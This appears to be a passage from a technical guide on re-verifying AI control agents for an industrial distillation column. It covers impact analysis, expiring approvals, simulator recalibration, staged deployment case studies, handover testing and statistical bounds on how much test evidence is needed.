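*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) argues that most changes in the behaviour of language-model agents originate outside the team that owns them, for example when a supplier retires a model or another department revises a policy. Song proposes checking each change for regressions against a versioned contract, a written statement of what the agent must do, what it must not do and when it must hold back. No controlled experiment has tested this method yet. Once a supplier withdraws the approved model, the operator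 can't roll back to it, so the check must be finished before then or the fallback controller must take over.

Changes of use are easy to overlook because the software and equipment stay the same. If one operator now watches two units, switching off a failing agent may take several minutes longer, and an upset that used to be harmless could reach the trip point.

### How thorough the check has to be

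Engineers use impact analysis to decide how thorough the check after each change has to be. They trace what the change could affect and decide which earlier evidence still applies. If every repaired cable led to a complete series of tests, people would soon stop reporting repairs. Whether the law also treats a change as a modification is a separate question.

A simple way to do this is to mark every entry in the baseline file as reuse, recheck or revise. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that applies these marks to parts of an assurance case (a structured safety argument with its evidence). For example, if a crew fits a different type of level gauge on the column, engineers can reuse the steam valve measurements, but they must recheck the stuck-gauge scenario and revise the entry on what the gauge and the trip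 have in common.

The marks then lead to one of these decisions:

- **Targeted tests** are enough if the agent is the same, the plant is still within the operating envelope, and engineers can measure what has changed.
- **Full regression**, which means running the whole regression test set, is necessary if the agent may behave differently anywhere in the envelope or if the plant's response has changed in ways that engineers can't pin down.
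- **New approval** is necessary if the change affects the envelope, the agent's authority, its requirements or the independent safety layer.

New weights should trigger at least a full regression test. Software engineers normally choose tests by tracing which parts of a program an edit can affect. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that this does not work for a retrained module, because there is no edited source code to trace. Editing a language model's prompt causes similar trouble. According to Song, a change to a long prompt that fixes one case routinely breaks another.

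Engineers can decide what to check first by running the old and new versions of the agent on the same recorded data. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a test for model updates that checks only the cases where the two versions disagree. Under realistic updates, they agree in 80% to 99.9% of cases. Such agreement is weaker evidence for a control agent, because each valve move affects the next state. Two versions that agree on nearly all recorded states could still bring the column to different operating states.

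### Graded checks and approvals that expire

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, such as robots, calls for an impact analysis of every safety-relevant change. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests. A change to the robot's body, its physical authority, its core behaviour or people's exposure to hazards may require a renewed evaluation of the whole system. Tracing each incident or change to the claims and tests it affects means operators need not recertify everything each time.

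The survey also warns against deploying an update just because its average score has improved. In Song's hypothetical example, a release raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but gets 4% worse on a rule that the agent must never break.

Hsu and colleagues instead propose that approval for AI agents in banks have an expiry date and a list of events that void it earlier. The list would normally include a new area of use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that can alter tested behaviour. Other changes may require only partial retesting. In their two worked examples, the approval lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first.

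If everyone forgets to re-verify the agent, an expiring approval would return the column to the fallback controller, whereas a missed annual check leaves the agent running. The expiring approval seems better, although the handover could cause trouble if it happened during an upset. The control room should therefore get several weeks' warning and switch over while the column is steady.

A one-month interval is probably too short for the column. Twelve full checks a year would take a lot of staff time, and people might start signing renewals without looking at the results. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues consider revoking approval automatically every so many days unless someone re-asserts or re-validates it. For a plant, re-assertion alone would be too weak, because it wouldn't test how the agent handles a fouled reboiler.

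The two proposals fit together well, since an approval can expire on a set date while the impact analysis determines what is needed to renew it after a change. There is little practical evidence for either yet. The robot survey gives no numerical thresholds for a minor change, and Hsu and colleagues list as an open question which changes need a full new evaluation, so operators have to decide this themselves.

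### A replaced valve

Suppose the column's draw-off valve sticks and a crew replaces it with one of the same model. This may count as a replacement in kind under the US process safety rule, but valve work is still on the column's trigger list because the new valve could affect how the agent performs. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot's replaced gripper, which can invalidate behaviour that no software rollback restores. A rollback might not help with the valve either, because the baseline version would also have to work with the new one.

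While the fallback controller runs the column, engineers measure the flow through the new valve at several openings and find it within 3% of the figures in the baseline file. But the new valve responds to a command change of half a percent, while the old one needed 2% before it moved. If the old valve was already sticking when the operator approved the agent, the agent may make moves that are too large for the new one, and the level could start to swing.

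The engineers decide to run targeted tests. They put the new valve's measured response into the simulator, then test steady running at 80, 100 and 120 tonnes an hour and recovery from a high level at 118. They also let the agent run the column for a week with extra supervision. If it passes, the approval remains valid until its original expiry date, and they add the new valve's measurements to the file.

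The decision would be different for a valve with the same maximum flow but another flow characteristic. At half opening, a linear valve passes 50% of its maximum flow, while a common type of equal-percentage valve passes about 14% at the same pressure drop. The same draw-off command would then produce a different flow, so the agent would need full regression testing and probably either retraining or a correction applied to its commands before they reach the valve.

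### A new feed composition

Suppose the plant buys a feed in which the light part makes up 55% instead of 40%. The feed rate stays between 80 and 120 tonnes an hour, so an operator who watches only that figure might see no reason for a check.

At 100 tonnes an hour, the column now has to boil off 55 tonnes instead of 40. At approval, the steam valve was 62% open at this feed rate. If steam use rises in proportion to the amount boiled off and steam flow is proportional to the valve's opening, the new opening is

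$$62\%\times\frac{55}{40}\approx85\%.$$

The valve would be fully open at a feed of about 117 tonnes an hour, even with a clean reboiler. Retraining can't fix that.

The new feed needs a new approval because the existing one covers only one feedstock. The Liaison Council also considers re-verification necessary when a product's composition changes. Until the new approval is ready, the fallback controller runs the column whenever the column receives the new feed. Engineers first check whether the liquid at the bottom has a different density, which could affect both the gauge and the trip. They then add the mixture to the simulator and rerun every scenario.

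If the agent passes, a reasonable upper limit for the new feed would be 105 tonnes an hour, where the steam valve is about 90% open and still has some reserve. An opening above 90% would no longer clearly indicate fouling, so the trigger based on it needs a new value too. The old approval remains valid for the old feed, as long as the control room always knows which feed is in the column.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

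The new feed would be harder to catch if its light part rose by one percentage point with each of fifteen deliveries, because each step would look like normal variation. Changes to the agent can be hard to catch for the same reason if an engineer widens its permitted valve range a little every month, or retrains it ten times with small changes instead of once with a large one. People may do this deliberately to avoid a new approval, which takes months, while a targeted test takes a day. They may also do it in good faith, since working in small steps is normally good engineering and makes faults easier to trace.

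The operator should therefore allow small changes, but compare every new version and every new plant condition with the last fully approved state as well as with the previous step. Ten updates that each alter 3% of the agent's decisions could alter up to 30% in total. The operator can also require full regression after, say, five targeted checks. Someone other than the person proposing a change should decide how thoroughly to check it, with the list of earlier changes at hand.

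Splitting also gives a harmful change more chances to pass a test by mistake. If a test wrongly passes a harmful version 5% of the time, and ten harmful versions are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The test in *Pay Only for Disagreement* therefore controls its error rate over a whole sequence of updates.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) offers another safeguard, in which developers declare before training where an update may change the model's decisions, and then test whether its decisions elsewhere have stayed the same. The resulting guarantee also covers a series of updates. On the column, engineers could declare that retraining for a fouled reboiler may change the agent's moves only when the steam valve is more than 80% open. If later versions also behave differently with the valve half open, the test should show it. This works only if the declared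 region is narrow, and the agent's behaviour inside that region still needs testing.

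## Carrying out a re-verification and acting on the result

When a date or a trigger makes a re-verification due, the order of the work matters, because a mistake in one step can spoil the steps after it. If engineers recalibrate the simulator with readings from a faulty gauge, for example, they build the gauge's error into every later test. A full re-verification of a new version on the column would go as follows:

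1. Freeze the version.
2. Review the alarms and overrides since the last check.
3. Recheck the assumptions in the baseline file.
4. Recalibrate the simulator on recent plant data.
5. Run the regression test set and new stress scenarios.
6. Test the trip and the handover to the fallback controller.
7. Run the version in shadow mode, which means on live data but without applying its outputs.
8. Let operators enter its outputs by hand.
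9. Let it move the valves itself (in closed loop) under close supervision.
10. Obtain a signature from someone who did not build the update.

Engineers can usually skip shadow mode and the stage with operators in a scheduled check of an unchanged agent, because that version already runs the column. After a small change, they carry out only the steps that are needed according to the impact analysis.

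Research offers little guidance on repeating a check. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 on how agents behave in tests. The count does not measure quality, but an operator looking for a ready-made method will find few to choose from.

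### Freezing the version and reviewing the year

Engineers first stop all retraining and edits to the agent's files. They then compute the checksum of the running version and compare it with the recorded one. If the two differ, someone has changed the agent without recording it, and testing has to wait until the operator knows what changed. The freeze lasts until sign-off because even a small fix during testing creates a new version, which the earlier test results don't cover.

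The record should also include the control system's release. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces AI functions as a standard part of its CENTUM control system from release R7.02, on sale from 19 November 2026. If an agent's functions come with the control system, a routine upgrade could change both at once.

The review of alarms and overrides should produce new test scenarios. Suppose operators switched off the column's agent 14 times during the year, 9 of them within an hour of a feed increase, and nobody noticed the pattern because different shifts were on duty. The stress scenarios should then include a fast feed increase even if the level never exceeded its limit, since the operators may have stepped in just in time. The review should also re-examine alarms that were closed as "no fault found" but came back within a few weeks.

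The assumptions need to be checked again, not just signed off from last year's list. A technician compares the level gauge with an independent measurement, and a process engineer calculates how much heat the reboiler now transfers. Visiting the control room at night is a more reliable way to check whether someone still watches the level on every shift than reading the staffing plan.

### Recalibrating the simulator

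A reinforcement learning agent may still depend on a plant model that needs maintenance, although suppliers sometimes present the method as control without a model. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) write in *Smart control, real impact* that the method avoids reliance on predefined models, but the agent in their workflow trains in a simulator built from two years of plant history. Yokogawa (2022) reports generating the simulator for a Japanese chemical plant from design information instead. Both kinds of simulator become outdated. Design information describes clean equipment, and a two-year history mixes several states of the plant, none of which may be the present one.

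An outdated simulator can make a poor agent look safe. At a feed of 100 tonnes an hour, the column's steam valve was 62% open at approval and 81% open a year later, after the reboiler had fouled. If the opening rises in proportion to the feed, at 118 tonnes an hour the valve would be about 73% open with the clean reboiler and 96% open with the fouled one. An agent recovering from a high level could therefore open the valve by another 27 percentage points in the old simulator, but by only 4 on the real column.

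To recalibrate, engineers could fit the reboiler's heat transfer to eight weeks of recent data and check the predictions against two other weeks. They should adjust only quantities whose change has a physical explanation. If the simulator matches the plant only after someone changes the diameter of the column, something else is wrong. If the recent data lack high feeds, the operator can raise the feed for a day under the fallback controller so engineers can check the simulator at 118 tonnes.

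According to BIC Magazine's *KBC, a Yokogawa company, releases Petro-SIM 7.7*, the Petro-SIM simulator lets users feed plant data into models that correct themselves against operating conditions. This could save work, but engineers should switch off the correction during the tests so that every version of the agent is tested on the same simulated plant. They also need to know what the program corrected, since a fouled reboiler and a faulty steam meter can look alike in the data.

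It helps to keep the old simulator and run both versions of the agent in both simulators. The invented results below give the largest distance from the target level, in points, during recovery from a high level at 118 tonnes:

| Version | Simulator from approval | Recalibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline version | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Retrained version | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The retrained version looks slightly worse than the baseline version in the old simulator, so an engineer still using that simulator might reject it. In the recalibrated simulator, the baseline version breaks the 5-point limit, while the retrained version passes with a warning. These results also rule out rolling back to the baseline version until a crew has cleaned the reboiler.

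### Regression tests and new scenarios

Because engineers may have tuned the new version on the stored scenarios, someone who took no part in the training should write new scenarios after the freeze. A good start is to vary the stored tests slightly, for example by testing a recovery at 116 tonnes with low steam pressure instead of 118 tonnes with normal pressure. If the level strays at most 3.2 points in the stored tests and 4.7 in the variations, the version passes both, but the gap suggests that it has been fitted too closely to the stored tests.

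The agent can also depend on quirks of the simulator. If the simulated valves respond instantly, the agent may learn fast, small moves that a real valve can't follow. Engineers can test for this by adding a delay that the training did not include.

Replaying past plant data avoids the simulator's errors, but it shows only the first move the new version would have made, because the recorded level responded to whatever controlled the valves at the time.

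### Faults that separate tests miss

A system can pass every test and still have a problem if each test covers only one part. Mirto and colleagues construct an example with several AI agents that help to commission an industrial drive, the equipment that powers and controls a motor. The drive reports an intermittent fault from excessive current. A software tool returns settings stored before an update to the drive's built-in software. An agent uses these settings to recommend a higher current limit and a restart, although the new limit is unsafe after the update. No one consults the agent that monitors temperature, and a duplicate restart instruction goes out through a second channel. The operator then accepts the remaining suggestion, and the log doesn't record which settings it came from.

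Mirto and colleagues point out that every component in such a case can pass its own tests, and that a check of any single aspect would find one defect but miss the episode as a whole. They invented the combination of faults and chose its thresholds for illustration, so the example shows how a joint fault could develop but not how often joint faults occur.

The same thing can happen less dramatically on the column. Suppose the calibration procedure accepts a level gauge that reads within 2 points of the true value, and the gauge reads 1.5 points low. In a test on the running column, the reading rises to 4.2 points above target, within the limit of 5. Both checks pass, even though the true level is 5.7 points above target.

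Some scenarios should combine faults and follow them from the sensor to the final valve movement. Ten common faults give 45 pairs, which engineers can run overnight in a fast simulator. The 120 combinations of three are also feasible, but as the number of combinations grows, it eventually makes more sense to pick faults with a common cause, such as a cold night that thickens a liquid and slows a valve.

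### Testing the trip and the handover

A trip test should cover everything from the liquid at the sensor to the closed feed valve. A test that only injects an electronic signal would miss a blocked pipe between the column and the sensor. If the sensor sits in a separate chamber beside the column, a crew can fill the chamber without overfilling the column. The operator also compares the number of real demands on the trip with the assumed rate of one every ten years.

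Engineers should test the handover in several ways, because different events can make it necessary. The supervisor may press the button, the agent's computer may stop, the agent may keep sending the same value, or the connection may fail. Donepudi and colleagues describe an agent that runs on its own station and exchanges data with the control system over a standard industrial link. On the column, someone should disconnect such a link and check whether the fallback controller detects the loss within seconds or leaves both valves in their last positions. A handover passes if the level stays within 5 points and the valves don't jump, at both 80 and 120 tonnes an hour.

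### From shadow mode to closed loop at ENEOS Materials

A well-known example of the last stages before full control comes from an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Neither PID control nor more advanced control could manage two of the column's valves when the weather changed, so operators moved them by hand. Yokogawa's agent took over both valves. It uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The agent's task is to keep the liquid level near its target and to use as much waste heat as possible instead of steam.

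JSR and Yokogawa tested the agent in stages. They used past operating data to check whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. On live data, they also checked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the agent's instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that operators entered the agent's valve positions into the control system themselves. The agent then controlled the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with the plant's existing interlocks in place and planned responses to a malfunction. This followed about seventeen months of preparation, starting in August 2020.

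Each stage can reveal different faults. In shadow mode on the invented column, engineers would notice missing inputs, late outputs and impossible commands. They would learn little about stability, because the agent's moves have no effect. If it commands more steam and none arrives, it may keep repeating the command, making its performance look worse than it would be in real control. When operators enter the agent's outputs by hand, the column responds, but the typing adds a delay and operators leave out moves they dislike. Engineers should log every omission with its reason. Only closed-loop operation shows whether the agent and the column together settle or start to swing, so its first days should have a steady feed and an extra person in the control room.

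Operators' opinions need careful handling at this point. A Yokkaichi staff member recalls that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the agent, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it. An unfamiliar move is therefore not in itself a failure, but the process engineer should be able to replay it and explain why it worked.

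The trial continued after a turnaround and lasted about a year in total, and the companies announced the agent's formal adoption on 30 March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation across a difference of about 40°C between summer and winter, no off-specification product and 40% less steam than under manual control. All these figures come from the companies. The steam figure compares the agent only with manual control, so it does not show whether the agent's performance changed during the year.

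### Did the same model return after the turnaround?

The companies' accounts differ on whether the AI agent was changed after the shutdown, which matters for re-verification. In the adoption release, they state that the same AI control model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during the shutdown. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president repeats this and also mentions variations in the raw material. Donepudi and colleagues, all from Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, write that the agent resumed without retraining. But according to Yokogawa's later case study, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the turnaround. Yokogawa had modified it using information on the agent's behaviour and data analyses from the plant.

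If the same model returned to service, only the plant had changed. Engineers would have had to test the model against the modified equipment, and the 35 days would still be evidence of how it performed in the old plant. The following year of operation would show that one frozen policy kept working after one set of modifications. That would be encouraging, but the release does not describe the modifications, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they were.

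If a new version started in April, both the plant and the agent had changed. The new version would have needed a full regression test and its own staged start, and the 35 days would apply only to a version no longer in service. The year of operation would still be evidence for the new version, but it would not show whether the old one could have handled the modified plant.

Both accounts could be loosely true. The "same model" might mean the same design with new settings, or the old model may have run briefly before its replacement. The case study is more specific, giving a month and describing what went into the modification, so it seems safer to assume that the version changed. Either way, ENEOS Materials is a poor precedent for skipping re-verification after a turnaround. Version numbers and checksums from before and after the shutdown would show whether the model changed.

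### One section at a time at Fadhili

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several FKDPP agents control the unit that uses an amine solution to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled its core process (Yokogawa, 2025). The company first built a simulator, where it trained the agents and evaluated their reliability. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that these evaluations covered a wide range of disturbances and the agents' behaviour near limits. Yokogawa then connected the agents to the existing control system, keeping the plant's safety functions in place.

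The company's initial results are 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and far fewer manual interventions. In October 2025 a detailed evaluation was still under way.

A staged rollout makes it easier to locate a fault, but each new agent changes the conditions for those already running. If the agent that cleans the liquid uses less steam, more acidic gas stays in the liquid, and the agent that controls absorption may have to circulate more liquid. Engineers therefore have to retest the earlier sections along with the new one after every phase. They have to do the same when they bring several agents back one by one during a re-verification. Neither account of Fadhili covers what the companies will do when the plant or one of the agents later changes.

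### Signing off

At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa built the AI system and JSR evaluated its safety and validity. This gave the plant its own assessment, though both companies had an interest in a successful trial. JSR's head of production engineering and the Yokogawa manager who proposed the project had also served together on the committee that wrote Japan's guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety, which Yokogawa later used to check the agent. They knew the guidelines well, but an outsider might have asked different questions.

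A test report can include claims that nobody tested. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes trials at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen in which language-model agents wrote the control program for a small sorting station with a conveyor, a camera and a robot arm. The program stopped reading its sensors while it analysed an image. According to a deployment report, it would still detect every sensor event because it had already commanded the conveyor to stop. The source code confirmed only the order of the commands. Whether the program missed an event also depended on how soon the conveyor physically stopped and whether a sensor could change before the program read it again.

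Similar gaps can easily occur in a report on the column:

| Sentence in the report | What the test established | What would support the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "The fallback controller takes over." | The software sent the command to switch | Valve positions and level for ten minutes after the switch |
| "The agent copes with fouling." | It passed in a simulator with 20% less heat transfer | The same test with the measured heat transfer, and a supervised run at high feed |
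| "The trip works." | An injected signal closed the feed valve | A test that starts with liquid at the sensor |

The signer should also ask why the new version behaves differently from the old one. In the sorting trials, the program let the robot move in the background in one task and waited for it to finish moving in the next. This choice affects whether the program can watch the sensors while the robot moves. Liu and colleagues could not find a reason in the records for the change.

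The US process safety rule requires someone to authorise the change before the closed-loop run. The final signature turns that temporary permission into an approval with an expiry date. The approval should cover an exact version of the agent and a stated operating envelope. The number of scenarios and hours of operation needed to support the approval depends on the failure rate the operator wants to rule out.

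### When the agent fails the check

The operator should first put the column in a safe state, even if its average performance is good, and then look for the cause. Mirto and colleagues argue that a system should immediately block any single action that breaks a hard limit, whatever the overall rate of unsafe actions. On the column, one confirmed excursion beyond 5 points means a failed check, even after a thousand hours without one.

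Narrowing the operating envelope makes sense if the agent fails only in a known region. If it loses control of the level at a feed of 118 tonnes but handles 80 to 110 well, the operator could approve it up to 105 and let the fallback controller take over above that. The 5-tonne margin is needed because the handover would happen while the feed is rising, when the column is hardest to control. Engineers have to test the agent at the new upper limit and show that the failure doesn't also occur at lower feeds under other conditions, such as a colder steam supply.

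The operator can also restrict the agent to giving advice. This suits an agent whose choices are sound but whose connection to the valves has failed a test. It is too slow for tasks that need a reaction within seconds, and it brings back manual work that the plant may no longer have staff for. An agent that gave wrong commands at high feed will also give wrong advice there, so the screen should show where the advice is unreliable.

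A rollback is appropriate if the new version is at fault and the baseline version still suits the plant. At Yokkaichi, a staff member said that if a new model under development didn't work, they could go right back to the current one. This option is useful as long as the plant has not changed since the current model last ran.

Switching the agent off is the right choice if nobody knows the cause or the failure could recur anywhere in the envelope. It is also the default if the operator can't decide among the other responses within the shift. The exception is a failed handover test, because an abrupt switch-off could cause an upset if the fallback controller can't take over smoothly. In that case, the crew should bring the feed down to a steady, moderate rate and put an experienced operator at the valves before disconnecting the agent. If the trip has failed its test, switching off the agent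 doesn't fix the problem, and the column may have to shut down until the trip works.

### Finding the cause and returning to service

After a failed test, engineers need an observation that separates the possible causes before they repair the most likely one and run the test again. In the sorting trials, one agent received corrupted messages from an input module and suspected the communication settings. It inspected the individual bytes only after an outside request, and then found that its program read five bytes of a six-byte reply. Repeating the communication test would have produced the same error. If the column's level swings at a feed of 115 tonnes, engineers can put the fallback controller in charge at the same feed. If the swing continues, a sticking valve becomes more likely than a bad policy.

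The agent can return to service when the following conditions hold:

- Engineers can reproduce the failure, and it disappears when they correct the cause.
- The corrected version passes the whole regression test set, including the failed scenario, which stays in the set permanently.
- The handover works with the corrected version.
- Someone who did not make the repair signs the approval.
- The agent restarts at a steady feed and goes through the supervised stages again.

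If the failure never recurs but nobody finds its cause, the first condition still isn't met. The operator may then allow the agent to give advice while engineers collect more data.

Before the restart, someone should compare the agent's records with the real valve positions. Liu and colleagues warn that a machine may have completed a movement even though its confirmation was lost. A restarted agent on the column might similarly have the draw-off valve recorded as 40% open when an operator has since moved it to 55%.

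### Operators out of practice

All four responses to a failed check rely to some extent on people who can run the plant without the agent. Before the agent controlled them, the two valves at Yokkaichi needed manual attention around the clock. Afterwards, the operator "did not need to do anything", according to the vice president interviewed by Hydrocarbon Processing. The companies count this as a benefit, and it probably is one on most days, since it reduces workload and leaves less room for human error. But plant staff also say that if things go wrong they can stop the agent and return to normal operation of the control system, which for these valves meant moving them by hand.

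A rough calculation shows how much practice operators at a plant in that position could lose. If five crews share the year equally, each used to control the valves for about 1,750 hours a year. If the agent now hands over six times a year for an hour each time, each crew averages a little over an hour. New operators may never have controlled the valves manually, and ENEOS Materials mentions the retirement of experienced staff as a challenge for the industry. The companies have not published any evidence that operators at Yokkaichi have lost skill, so this remains a risk to test for.

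The invented column's conventional fallback controller reduces the problem, but operators still need to take over by hand if the level gauge fails, because the fallback controller uses the same gauge. Each crew could run the column manually for two hours every quarter at a steady feed, and practise upsets in the simulator. Engineers should record how far the level strays and compare it with the manual runs from before start-up.

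The re-verification should include these results. If a crew can't hold the level by hand at 110 tonnes, the operator can't count manual control as a fallback at that feed. The operator then has to train the crew or lower the limit until the crew can hold the level.

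## How much evidence a re-verification needs

Before engineers test a new version, the operator has to decide how many scenarios and hours of operation will be enough. The amount of testing matters even when every test succeeds. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, compare 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200. Both success rates are 100%, but 200 landings are much stronger evidence.

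### Counting scenarios

Let $p$ be the probability that the column's agent fails a randomly drawn scenario by letting the level stray more than 5 points from target. If the scenarios are independent, the agent passes $n$ of them in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a bad version can pass by luck. To keep the chance of this at 5% or less, the operator needs

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

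For $p=0.01$ the formula gives 298.1, so the test needs 299 scenarios. An agent that fails at least 1% of scenarios would pass all 299 at most 5% of the time. In this sense, an operator whose agent passes them all can claim a failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence. Claiming a failure probability below 0.1% takes 2,995 scenarios. By the same formula, 10 safe landings out of 10 only support a failure probability below 26%, and 200 out of 200 support one below 1.5%.

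If the operator allows one failure, a bad version can pass in more ways, so the test has to be longer. The condition becomes

$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}\le 0.05 .$$

| Claim at 95% confidence | Scenarios, no failure allowed | Scenarios, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 46 |
| Less than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Less than 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Less than 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

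The longer test rejects fewer good versions. A version that fails 0.1% of scenarios has a 74% chance of passing the test of 299 scenarios, which allows no failures, and a 92% chance of passing the test of 473, which allows one. On the column, any breach of the 5-point limit fails the check, so the operator has to use the failure-free test for that limit. The longer test suits less strict criteria, such as staying within the warning value of 4 points.

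The operator has to choose the test beforehand. Suppose engineers plan 299 scenarios, see one failure and then extend the test to 473. This gives a version that fails 1% of scenarios a second way to pass, and raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Picking a winner from many candidates raises the chance of accepting such a version even more. If engineers train twenty candidates that each fail 1% of scenarios, and test each on its own 299 scenarios, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all of them. They then have to test the winner again on new scenarios.

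The risk of a wrong approval adds up over repeated re-verifications in the same way. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) divides a single error budget among repeated certification tests of a controller, in the order the tests start. On the column, the operator could give half of the 5% to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on. The first failure-free test for the 1% claim would then need 368 scenarios instead of 299, and the tenth would need 988. The chance of ever approving a version that fails at least 1% of scenarios would stay below 5%, however many versions engineers submit.

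### From scenarios to running hours

Normal operation does not come in separate scenarios, so engineers count hours instead. If some event occurs at a steady average rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in a time $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record:

$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

The closed-loop trial at ENEOS Materials lasted 840 hours. If a kind of event never occurred in that time, the upper limit on its rate is one per 280 hours, or about 31 a year. A full year without an event lowers the limit to three a year. To show a rate below one a year, the same agent has to run for three years without an event. If one event occurs, the limit rises to about $4.7/T$, and the same claim requires nearly five years of operation.

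These times are a problem for the column's high-level trip. IEC 61511 treats a trip as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year. Periodic tests can then find most hidden faults before the trip has to act. The column's designers assumed one demand in ten years, and therefore one overfilling in a thousand years. A year without a demand is still consistent with three demands a year, or one overfilling in about 33 years. It would take 30 years without a demand to confirm the designers' assumption.

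The operator can use the trip's record to refute such an assumption, but not to confirm it. If the true rate is one demand in ten years, the chance of at least one demand in a given year is about 10%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. One demand in a year justifies an investigation, and after two the operator should stop relying on the assumption.

Engineers can avoid the 30 years by using a monitor that hands control to the fallback controller before the level reaches the trip point. Suppose the operator permits ten such handovers a year and switches the agent off if it uses them up. If 299 independent handover tests without a failure show that fewer than 1% of handovers end in a demand on the trip, the agent causes fewer than $10\times0.01=0.1$ demands a year through failed handovers, which is the designers' figure. Engineers can run most of these tests in the simulator. An update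 to the agent does not change the monitor, but it may change the situations in which handovers happen. If a new version lets the level rise faster, the fallback controller has less time, and engineers have to repeat the tests from those starting points.

### When an update resets the count

All these figures assume that the agent stays the same, but a learning agent may change. If engineers retrain the column's agent every quarter and count only the current version's hours, no version has more than three months of evidence, and a record with no events supports an upper bound of only 12 events a year. With monthly retraining, the bound is 36. If an agent changes its parameters every few minutes, each version has only a few minutes of evidence.

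Researchers disagree about whether an update has to reset the count. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record still has some relevance, though it is hard to work out how much. For machine learning, however, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that using data from earlier versions is likely to be infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

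The disagreement depends on whether a small change to the software has a small effect on its behaviour. Engineers can't trace the effects of retraining as they can trace those of an edit to hand-written code, so the stricter view seems the better default for a retrained policy.

However, an update doesn't affect all the evidence. Li and Chen (2026), in *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change*, argue that a guarantee has to stay attached to the experiment that produced it. In their example, a simulator estimates how long equipment will last, and someone changes the cap on its estimates. A rule converts the old figures to the new ones. If the rule proves unreliable, direct observations of the new figures still count, but everything derived through the rule loses its support.

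On the column, trip tests and gauge calibrations therefore remain valid after the agent is retrained. If a technician later finds that the gauge's conversion from pressure to level was wrong, every result that relied on it becomes invalid, including those for the retrained agent. Li and Chen also show that two records can support the same conclusion today and still need different responses when a source can no longer be relied on, so the baseline file should state where each result came from.

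Engineers can also carry over individual results by replaying recorded runs. After an edit to a program that controls a simulated robot, *SCOPE* (2026) replays earlier successes through the new version and counts only full matches. The replay and its supporting steps took 0.54% to 1.36% of total development time. Similarly, if a new version of the column's controller would have given exactly the same commands at every step of a recorded upset, the level would have followed the same path, so the old success still counts. Replay suits an edited rule that rarely applies, but retrained weights will almost never reproduce every command exactly. Engineers can sometimes also reuse a formal proof after retraining, as a later section explains.

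### Credit for the old version's record

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much the evidence for an old system's reliability can count towards that of its replacement. It covers systems that respond to separate demands, such as a reactor protection system that must act when the temperature gets too high. For the column's agent, a demand might be a sudden increase in feed, and a failure would be a level more than 5 points from target.

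Let $q_A$ be the old version's probability of failure on a demand and $q_B$ the new version's. The assessor has to justify two beliefs:

$$P(q_A\le p_A)=1-\alpha_A\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(q_B\le q_A)=c .$$

The re-verification needs confidence, with a doubt of $\alpha_A$, that the old version's failure probability is at most $p_A$, and confidence $c$ that the new version is no worse. Both versions must also do the same job in the same environment, and the tests on the new version must be independent and typical of real use.

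Many probability distributions fit these two beliefs. The method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, chooses the one that gives the worst prediction for the new version after its tests. The assessor therefore doesn't have to invent a complete distribution, and cannot gain confidence from unjustified assumptions.

In one of the paper's numerical cases, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Both beliefs then hold together with a probability of at least 89%. In the worst case, the new system fails on every demand in the remaining 11%, so before any tests its expected failure probability is

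$$0.11\times1+0.89\times0.001\approx0.111 .$$

Ten tests without a failure reduce this to 0.00513, because a system that always fails would not have passed them. After 1,000 tests the figure is 0.00104. It then levels off at 0.001, however many more tests the system passes.

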